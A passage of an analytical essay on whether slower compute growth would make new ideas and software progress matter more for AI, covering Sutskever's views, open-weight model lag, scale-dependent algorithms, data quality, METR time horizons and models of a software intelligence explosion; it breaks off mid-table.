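Sutskever also thinks scaling led everyone to do the same thing, so that there are now "more companies than ideas". In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas but their computers were too small to show that the ideas worked. Lack of compute is no longer obviously the problem. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips, which Sutskever puts at about two of today's. He accepts that building the best system takes far more compute,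 especially when every company uses the same approach. But he thinks testing an important idea takes some compute, not the largest amount anyone has.

He later added that scaling will keep bringing improvements, though "something important" will still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. His view therefore allows for years of further progress from compute.

Slower compute growth would make ideas matter more in the way these arguments suggest only if compute contributes less to AI progress and software progress does not fall with it. It would also help if talented people moved from scaling to research and large gains remained for them to find.

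### Does compute's contribution fall?

When compute growth slows, software's share of AI progress rises unless software progress slows as much. That share may already have risen. Lohn and Musser reported that between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. Measured in logarithms, software accounted for about 20% of the combined growth. With compute growing fivefold a year, the estimates of software progress given earlier imply a share of 30% to 59%. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from image recognition and the newer ones mostly from language models.

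Sutskever's claim that each increase in compute now brings less is harder to support. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already warned of "sharply diminishing returns". Constantin notes that under the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, ten times the compute cuts a model's error in predicting text by only about 11%. But GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-3 after roughly two tenfold increases in compute, so small reductions in error can evidently bring large gains in ability.

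The current approach was still improving results in autumn 2026. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Results like this don't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods.

### Does software progress hold up?

Lohn and Musser expected the field to need ideas more as compute growth slowed, but they did not expect it to find enough of them. Algorithms would have to improve faster than they already were to make up for the slowdown, and Lohn and Musser thought algorithmic progress was "unlikely to fully offset" it.

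Sutskever's examples suggest a more optimistic view. If an experiment on the scale of the transformer paper needs two of today's chips, a company with 100,000 chips could run 50,000 such experiments at once, and slower growth in its chip supply would hardly matter.

Patel objected that the transformer became standard only because people kept testing it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI would know which idea was the next transformer if it had 50 of them. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else. That may be enough to prove an idea with a dramatic effect, but it would be harder to prove one whose benefit is modest in small runs and grows with training compute.

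AlexNet and the transformer are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having worked. Counts of the chips used to train them leave out the chips used on ideas that failed. If a laboratory must try hundreds of ideas to find one transformer, the search can take a lot of compute even though each test takes little. Critics of this view go further and argue that software progress itself depends on growing compute.

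Sutskever and Patel also disagreed about how much research compute SSI has compared with its rivals. SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever said that much of his rivals' compute goes to serving customers, but Patel's figure already excluded that cost. Sutskever also said that rivals divide the rest of their compute among many products and projects, which could matter a good deal if SSI is concentrating on a few ideas that nobody else is testing.

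### Does talent move to research?

Researchers have changed what they work on in response to hardware limits before. Lohn and Musser point out that researchers developed methods for splitting work among many chips largely because they feared single chips would stop improving. Constantin describes a similar response to slow memory. Chips are idle for much of a training run while data is fetched, and if memory speed had been the limit, training compute could have grown only threefold by 2030. FlashAttention, a method that makes a model access memory less often, tripled the training speed of GPT-2. With this and other improvements in software and hardware, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 two years later.

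Many researchers have expected progress to depend less on compute. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 59% of the more than 400 researchers CSET surveyed called compute the main cause of the past decade's progress, but only 40% expected it to be the main cause over the next decade. CSET warned that researchers may overrate the importance of research. *Resource Democratization*, an analysis of more than 500 responses, found more concern about talent and data than about compute. But these surveys covered the whole field, where most projects are small. Musser urged policymakers at the time not to plan around "a few important but anomalous language models". Such models have since become central to the industry.

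It is also unclear how many people could move from scaling to research, since OpenAI was already putting most of its R&D compute spending into experiments and other research in 2024. Some of those working on scaling are engineers who keep very large systems running, and they may not be suited to inventing a new way of learning. If investors lose interest in larger data centres, they may also pay for fewer researchers.

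Talent tends to follow compute as well. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A government that took Lohn and Musser's advice might train excellent researchers and then lose them to whoever had the most chips.

### Are there large gains left to find?

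Sutskever's best evidence is how people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, but it can't have prepared us for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People still learn these subjects from far fewer examples than a model needs, so a better way of learning must exist. Sutskever says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them openly.

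This is a good reason to think a large improvement is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it soon. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person between 2030 and 2045. Compute growth could slow well before then, and the field could go a long time without the new method it needs.

Learning from fewer examples helps where data is scarce, but it might not reduce total compute, because a model could do more computation on each example. Sutskever acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

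### Developers that are already short of compute

Some companies already have much less compute than their rivals, so their results are a partial test of how far ideas can make up for a lack of compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Many of the companies with less compute release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed.

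The gap in capability between open and closed models is small on some measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated public ones from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

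| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
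| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

What the gap implies depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good software would then be about ten months behind. If it is only three months behind, it has about half the leaders' effective compute, so it must be getting about five times as much effective compute from each chip as they are. If it is nine months behind, it is getting only about 1.3 times as much, and has made up for little of its disadvantage in compute.

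The tenfold figure is also uncertain. It covers total spending at two companies, neither of which made Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap in training compute may be smaller. Raschka notes that closed companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

Compute isn't the only thing that matters, though. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though its maker, Amazon, is one of the world's largest owners of data centres. Moonshot did better, perhaps because Amazon put less of its compute into the model or because Moonshot's methods are better.

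### Where the catching up came from

Nobody has measured how much original methods, copying and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) each contributed to the catching up. Epoch AI weighed the three and thinks distillation probably helped most.

Companies with little compute have produced original methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. Companies with less compute may also take more risks, since a failed experiment wastes more compute in a very large training run. But companies with more compute can run more experiments and gain more from improvements that work best at scale. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with less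 compute to find new methods faster, and thinks the opposite is more likely.

Other groups can often copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind o1 when it came out. It may have used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

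However, the leaders can copy too, and open models are especially easy to learn from. Copying has also not removed the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on other R&D compute than on their final training runs.

Distillation favours the followers more clearly, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, which could account for most or all of the fivefold advantage in the example above. Only about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

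The gains are uneven, however. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a harder science exam, compared with R1's 72%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use, which could be one reason open models trail further behind on private tests. Epoch AI concludes that companies with less compute can narrow a tenfold gap but probably can't close it.

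### Why following is weaker evidence than leading

A company that follows another avoids many dead ends because it knows which results are possible. Patel asked Sutskever what would happen if one company found the right approach and released a product. Sutskever replied that other companies wouldn't know how it worked, but they would know that "something different is possible, and that is information." They could also query the model and train on its answers.

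A steady lag of three or four months therefore shows that followers are advancing as fast as the leaders, who have far more compute, but not how fast anyone would advance if the leaders had less. If the leaders slowed, the followers might catch up within a year, but they would then have nobody to copy and would have to find the next improvement themselves.

A company with little compute would provide much better evidence if it stayed in the lead for a year or so, but none has. Most of these companies use the same basic approach as the leaders, and Sutskever argues that compute matters most when everyone does that. He would expect them to be behind, so their being behind isn't strong evidence against him either.

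SSI is a better test, because it is trying something different with less money than its largest rivals. But it has also been looking for more compute, and in July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's newest chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By late August it had raised $7 billion and had yet to show a product, though one might be close, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). If its first model matched the leading models without learning from them, that would support Sutskever's view more than anything the open-weight companies have done.

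## The view that new ideas slow down when compute does

Slower compute growth will make ideas matter more only if software progress doesn't slow too. Some researchers expect that it will, for two reasons. Testing ideas takes compute, so a laboratory that gets fewer new chips will learn less from its ideas. Some software improvements also help mainly in large training runs, so part of what looks like software progress would stop if those runs stopped growing.

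### Why experiments might set the pace

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the sceptics' argument that progress would gradually slow in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. On this view, the laboratory could still learn to choose and design its experiments better, but these improvements would eventually run out, while ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each new one would take more experiments than the last.

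Whitfill and colleagues used this mechanism to forecast the time horizon of AI models. METR, which tests what AI models can do, devised this measure and times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

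In the model, as in the idea-production equation, A is software efficiency, E is experiment compute, and k/b is the return to research effort. C is training compute, Y is the time horizon, and all growth rates are in logarithms. The derivation has four steps.

1. The horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. Its growth is therefore g × (growth of C + growth of A), where g is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
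2. Software progress depends only on experiment compute. In the long run, growth of A = (k/b) × growth of E.
3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, so C and E both grow as fast as the total. Growth of Y then equals g × (1 + k/b) × growth of R&D compute.
4. The horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model that can happen only if g is constant, and Whitfill and colleagues assume it will stay so.

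The coefficient on "growth of R&D compute" is now fixed, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. With estimates of about 0.45 for g and 0.95 for k/b, the coefficient is roughly 0.9. Growth is measured in logarithms here, so after halving, compute that had grown fivefold a year would grow about 2.2-fold, and a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

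The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is an assumption. Compute and staff both grew steadily over time between 2019 and 2025, so the same data would also fit software improving at its own pace regardless of compute. Step 3 could also fail if a company protected its final training runs at the expense of experiments, or vice versa.

### The check on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested step 4 on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods, so A is fixed within a family. If g is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give straight lines with the same slope. Some of the horizons for Llama came from running METR's own tasks, though with less care than METR usually takes, and the rest were inferred from other benchmarks.

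The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after correcting for how Meta trained Llama. Meta used the same amount of text for every size of the model, which is far more than the smaller ones can use efficiently.

This is reasonable support for step 4, but it can't support step 2, because methods don't change within a family. The lines also flatten a little at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues let g fall as compute rises, a slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

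### The forecasts

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections for compute through 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterward. If the old compute trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. Completing one-month tasks 80% of the time would come seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI makes a smaller share of the progress they require before compute growth slows.

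Whitfill and colleagues calculate these dates by assuming that labour, human or artificial, never limits research. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress in which AI improves AI software without additional hardware). They acknowledge this and offer the forecast only for a world where that explosion does not happen.

An appendix adds labour back into the calculation. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67. With the weight of one-third used in the earlier calculations, the fall is about 47%.

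Labour makes little difference here because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute. If compute growth fell from 5 times to 2.2 times a year, research labour would have to grow about 8-fold every year to make up for it at a weight of 0.67, and about 100-fold at a weight of one-third. No company can hire that fast. Automated researchers might multiply that fast for a while, in which case the result would depend on how well labour can replace experiments.

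### What METR has measured since

The time horizon has grown much faster than either version of the forecast predicted. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

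At the current pace, models would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, around September 2027. If the growth rate halved immediately, they would reach it in mid-2028, and at a quarter of today's rate, around the start of 2030. The 2033 forecast now looks much too late.

That doesn't refute the claim about slowdowns, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet. But the model also implies that horizon growth can speed up only if compute growth does. The horizon's growth rate has nearly doubled. For compute alone to explain this, OpenAI's total compute would have had to grow about 15-fold a year, but it grew fourfold in 2024 and 2025.

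One explanation for the acceleration is a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to the first reasoning models, in 2024, and says it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already measured tenfold yearly growth. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could increase reinforcement learning much faster than they bought chips while it was a small part of the total, but they can't do so indefinitely. If this is right, the acceleration was a one-off and fits the compute view quite well, though no slowdown had appeared by November.

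A second explanation fits this view less well. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says additional research labour roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, though he thinks one could still come later.

In its first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR took a position between the two. It expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", partly offset by more investment in algorithms. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have.

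The trend itself seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

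It is less clear how well the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on real research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the gap may be widening.

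### Improvements that need scale

Slower compute growth could also hold back software progress without affecting experiments. The main evidence is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, at a range of small sizes. They measured how much less compute the Transformer needed to predict text as well as the LSTM.

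| Point of comparison | Compute saved by the Transformer |
|---|---|
| Small runs, easier target | 7.9 times |
| Small runs, harder target | 29 times |
| Typical compute of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 times |
| Typical compute of 2023 (extrapolated, early Transformer) | 352 times |

On the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

A second improvement, a better balance between model size and training data, also saves more compute at larger scales. In 2020 OpenAI used its scaling law to recommend that developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model. The two approaches give similar results in small training runs, but at 2023 scale the Chinchilla approach reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

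By these estimates, efficiency rose about 3,360-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together raised efficiency by a factor of only 2.6.

Measured software progress can therefore continue when nobody has had a new idea. If a series of modern Transformers are all built the same way and their training compute grows about fourfold a year, their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind.

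If training compute grew only 1.5 times a year, the same 63% would shrink to about 15%. Whitfill and colleagues derived the same rule, that software progress is proportional to compute growth, but here the effect comes through training runs instead of experiments. A company that let its training runs grow more slowly to protect its experiments would keep finding new ideas at the old rate, but it would lose the rising return on ideas it already had.

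### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight chips. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figures are for about 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates the curves by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

Small errors in the slopes matter a great deal over that distance. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, though the two scale-dependent improvements would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Other estimates of the Transformer's advantage at the scales of its early years range from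 20-fold to 60-fold, below the 77-fold in the table. We can therefore be fairly certain of the direction of the effect, but not of its size at today's scale.

The 88% figure may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

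Forethought also worked out what would have happened without growth in training compute, using an earlier version of the paper that gave a larger total gain. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, and the compute needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

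The future need not look like this. As Forethought points out, if each scale of compute has its own set of useful improvements, past progress is a poor guide to how many exist at scales nobody has tried. Slower compute growth would also give researchers more time to find what works at each scale.

### Does finding them take scale too?

Researchers might still use small-scale experiments to discover improvements that help at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known algorithms by whether their benefits depend on compute, and uses published results to estimate how much training compute each one saves.

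| Algorithm | What it does | Compute saved | Needs scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | processes a whole passage at once | 20 to 50 times | yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | uses part of the model for each piece of text | 7 to 11 times | yes |
| Sparse attention | relates each piece of text to only some earlier ones | 4.8 to 7 times | yes |
| Rotary embeddings | tell the model the order of the text | 1.7 times | no |
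| Layer normalisation | keeps values inside the network stable | 1.7 times | no |

The large gains are all in the compute-dependent group. Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, suggests that this group may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

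The team's own experiments give this view only weak support. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Compared with the standard method, sparse attention needed nearly twice as much compute in the smaller model and about the same amount in the larger one. This improvement with size fits the view, but no compute-dependent method beat the standard one at either size. The combined saving from three supposedly compute-independent methods also fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold as the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods may depend on scale too, but help less as models grow.

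A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that one of the methods, multi-query attention, is meant to make trained models run more efficiently. The experiments measured only training.

Sutskever's point that the Transformer took few chips to develop is also evidence against a strong version of the claim. The Transformer was already far better than the LSTM at 2017 scale, so its inventors did not need the compute of 2023 to notice the difference.

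Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments are as large as the leading training runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown, and that one at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is a fair description, but it concedes much of Davidson's point, because a company with 100,000 chips can run hundreds of experiments of that size at once. Scale seems more clearly necessary for getting the full benefit of an improvement than for finding it.

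### Better data

The most serious challenge to both mechanisms is that much software progress may come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. An old model such as Llama 2 may well know more than a recent one about obscure forum posts from 2008, but there is little commercial demand for that knowledge.

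Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP a run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching recipes between the same years cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, well short of the product of the two, 44-fold, so the gains overlap.

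These runs were small, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large ones. A small model has limited capacity, so its data must be chosen carefully, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat many times in training. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The collections were also mostly selected from the same web crawl, and repeated selection can improve a fixed stock only so much. Patel and Han also think the recipes did more than the 3.7-fold figure suggests, because much research on models went into making very large runs possible.

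Epoch AI thinks data and scale dependence were both important. Its best evidence for the role of data is that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement.

Better text can help a model at a fixed size, so improving data may not require ever-larger training runs. It does require experiments, because developers have to train models on a data set to find out whether it is better. Those tests may take little compute, however, and some other inputs aren't compute, such as the practice environments developers build for reinforcement learning and the examples they pay experts to write. Synthetic data does take compute, since a model has to generate it.

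Three estimates show how fast software has improved at a fixed, small scale. Patel and Han's joint figure works out at 1.57 times a year. Gundlach's follow-up study, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, gives about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held constant. The third comes from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 6-fold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold is 1.9 times a year, and the post's rough guess is that better data accounts for the largest part of it.

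These rates are lower than most estimates of software progress, but well above zero. They leave out most of post-training, the source of many recent gains. But researchers achieved them while compute for experiments was growing quickly, so they don't show what would happen if that growth slowed.

### If both slow in proportion

Suppose again that training compute now grows by a factor of 5 each year and software efficiency by a factor of 3, so that effective compute grows by a factor of 15. The table compares two cases: software efficiency keeps tripling each year, or its growth slows in proportion to the growth of compute, as both mechanisms imply. The figures in brackets show how many years it would take to achieve the 15-fold growth in effective compute that now takes one year.

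| Growth of training compute | Effective compute if software progress holds | Effective compute if it slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 15 times (1 year) | 15 times (1 year) |
| 2.5 times a year | 7.5 times (1.3 years) | 4.7 times (1.8 years) |
| 1.5 times a year | 4.5 times (1.8 years) | 2 times (4 years) |

In the last row, software progress falls to about 1.3 times a year. If it fell only to 1.6 times, the rate two of the fixed-scale estimates suggest, effective compute would grow 2.4 times a year, which is much closer to the pessimistic case than the optimistic one.

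With the milder slowdown to 2.5 times a year, which is more likely by 2030, the two views differ by only about five months on how long it would take to make a year's progress at today's pace. Because software progress is so poorly measured, it would take several years of data to tell them apart. The earlier rise in software's share of total progress, from 41% to 73%, assumed that software progress would hold steady. If software progress also slows, in proportion to compute, its share stays at 41%.

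## The view that automated researchers could speed progress without more compute

A company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow, so its research labour could grow far faster than it could through hiring. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI progress could then keep accelerating without new chips.

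### The feedback loop

Better software lets a company run more automated researchers, or faster and more capable ones, on the same chips. Those researchers improve the software further, which gives the company still more research labour.

Ideas also get harder to find, so progress could slow down even while the number of researchers grows. Which of these wins depends on the returns to research, r: the number of times software doubles when the total labour spent on it so far doubles. (This is a different quantity from the exponent r in the earlier formula for substitution, which appears below under its usual name, ρ.)

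If r is 2, doubling the total research labour doubles software efficiency twice, so the company can run four times as many automated researchers. The next doubling of total labour takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, doubling the labour improves efficiency only 1.4-fold, and the next stage takes 1.4 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, slows when it is below 1, and stays steady at exactly 1, where every stage takes equally long.

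In the standard model of idea production, r equals ak/b if experiment compute is fixed and labour grows in step with software. With the earlier values of one-third for a and 0.95 for k/b, r is only about 0.3, far too low for an explosion.

### Estimates on either side of 1

Most published estimates are higher than that. Tadepalli compares several, including those in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. *Estimating Idea Production* gives the lowest estimate.

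| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
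| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none | 1 to 4 |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The central estimates also depend a good deal on judgement, as the steps behind Davidson and Houlden's figure show.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable researchers | 2.8 |
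| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stops getting larger, so no new scales open up | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the easier gains before 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's fourth step seems to reduce r by too little. Their model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so if both had been growing equally fast, stopping the growth of compute should cut r by half, but they cut it by only a quarter. Cutting r by half and using the same method for the last two steps gives an r of about 0.8, which means progress slows down.

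They give two reasons for the smaller cut. First, post-training depends less on large experiments. Second, the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, and growing compute has not let researchers run more of them. Critics use this second fact against the whole argument.

The fifth step, which cuts r by 44%, agrees fairly well with Forethought's later calculation of software progress at a small fixed scale. But nearly all the progress in that calculation came from the Transformer, and nobody can count on another invention like it.

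### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the immediate speed-up in several ways. Five researchers gave answers that imply software progress would be 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. The standard model gives about 15 times. In that model, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 5.5, but having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8 because they duplicate work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

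They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from compute and software combined, which is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute. Both estimates assume that a company has fully automated AI research and doesn't pause for safety checks or to let people understand the results.

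Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so the first forecast's three years of total progress would require six years of software progress in one year. If automation initially made software progress eight times as fast, the forecast could still come true even if the pace then fell somewhat during the year. The forecast therefore depends more on the initial speed-up than on whether r is above or below 1.

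The ten-year outcome requires a higher r and much more room for software to improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after full automation. Ten years of progress requires ten orders of magnitude, so this assumption alone rules out the ten-year outcome in about 40% of their simulations. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the limit at about 13 orders of magnitude.

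The evidence for any such limit is thin. The first part of the estimate compares the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain may use in a lifetime of learning with the 10^28 that might train an automated researcher, a gap of about four orders of magnitude. The rest comes from guesses about how far software could surpass the brain. One of the largest guesses applies the Chinchilla rule to brains and concludes that they get far too little data for their size. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, James Tillman doubts this guess, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

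The time each cycle of AI improvement takes also limits progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in this way. When Davidson and Houlden used some software gains in their simulation to shorten training runs, the rounded forecasts stayed the same.

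### The compute objection

All these forecasts assume that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is 1. If it is lower, even unlimited labour can speed progress only up to a limit while compute stays fixed. This is a more precise version of the sceptics' argument that better-designed experiments can't make up for a fixed stock of chips indefinitely.

The ceiling follows from the earlier equal-weights formula for research effort, (½ E^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ). Suppose experiment compute, E, stays at 1 while labour, L, grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so research effort approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). Software progress speeds up at most in proportion to research effort, so this is also the greatest possible speed-up.

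The table shows the ceiling for several values of ρ and the effect of the 900-fold rise in labour from Davidson and Houlden's scenario. The last column uses a compute weight of two-thirds, as in the earlier calculations, instead of a half.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 900 times the labour | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, compute weighted two-thirds |
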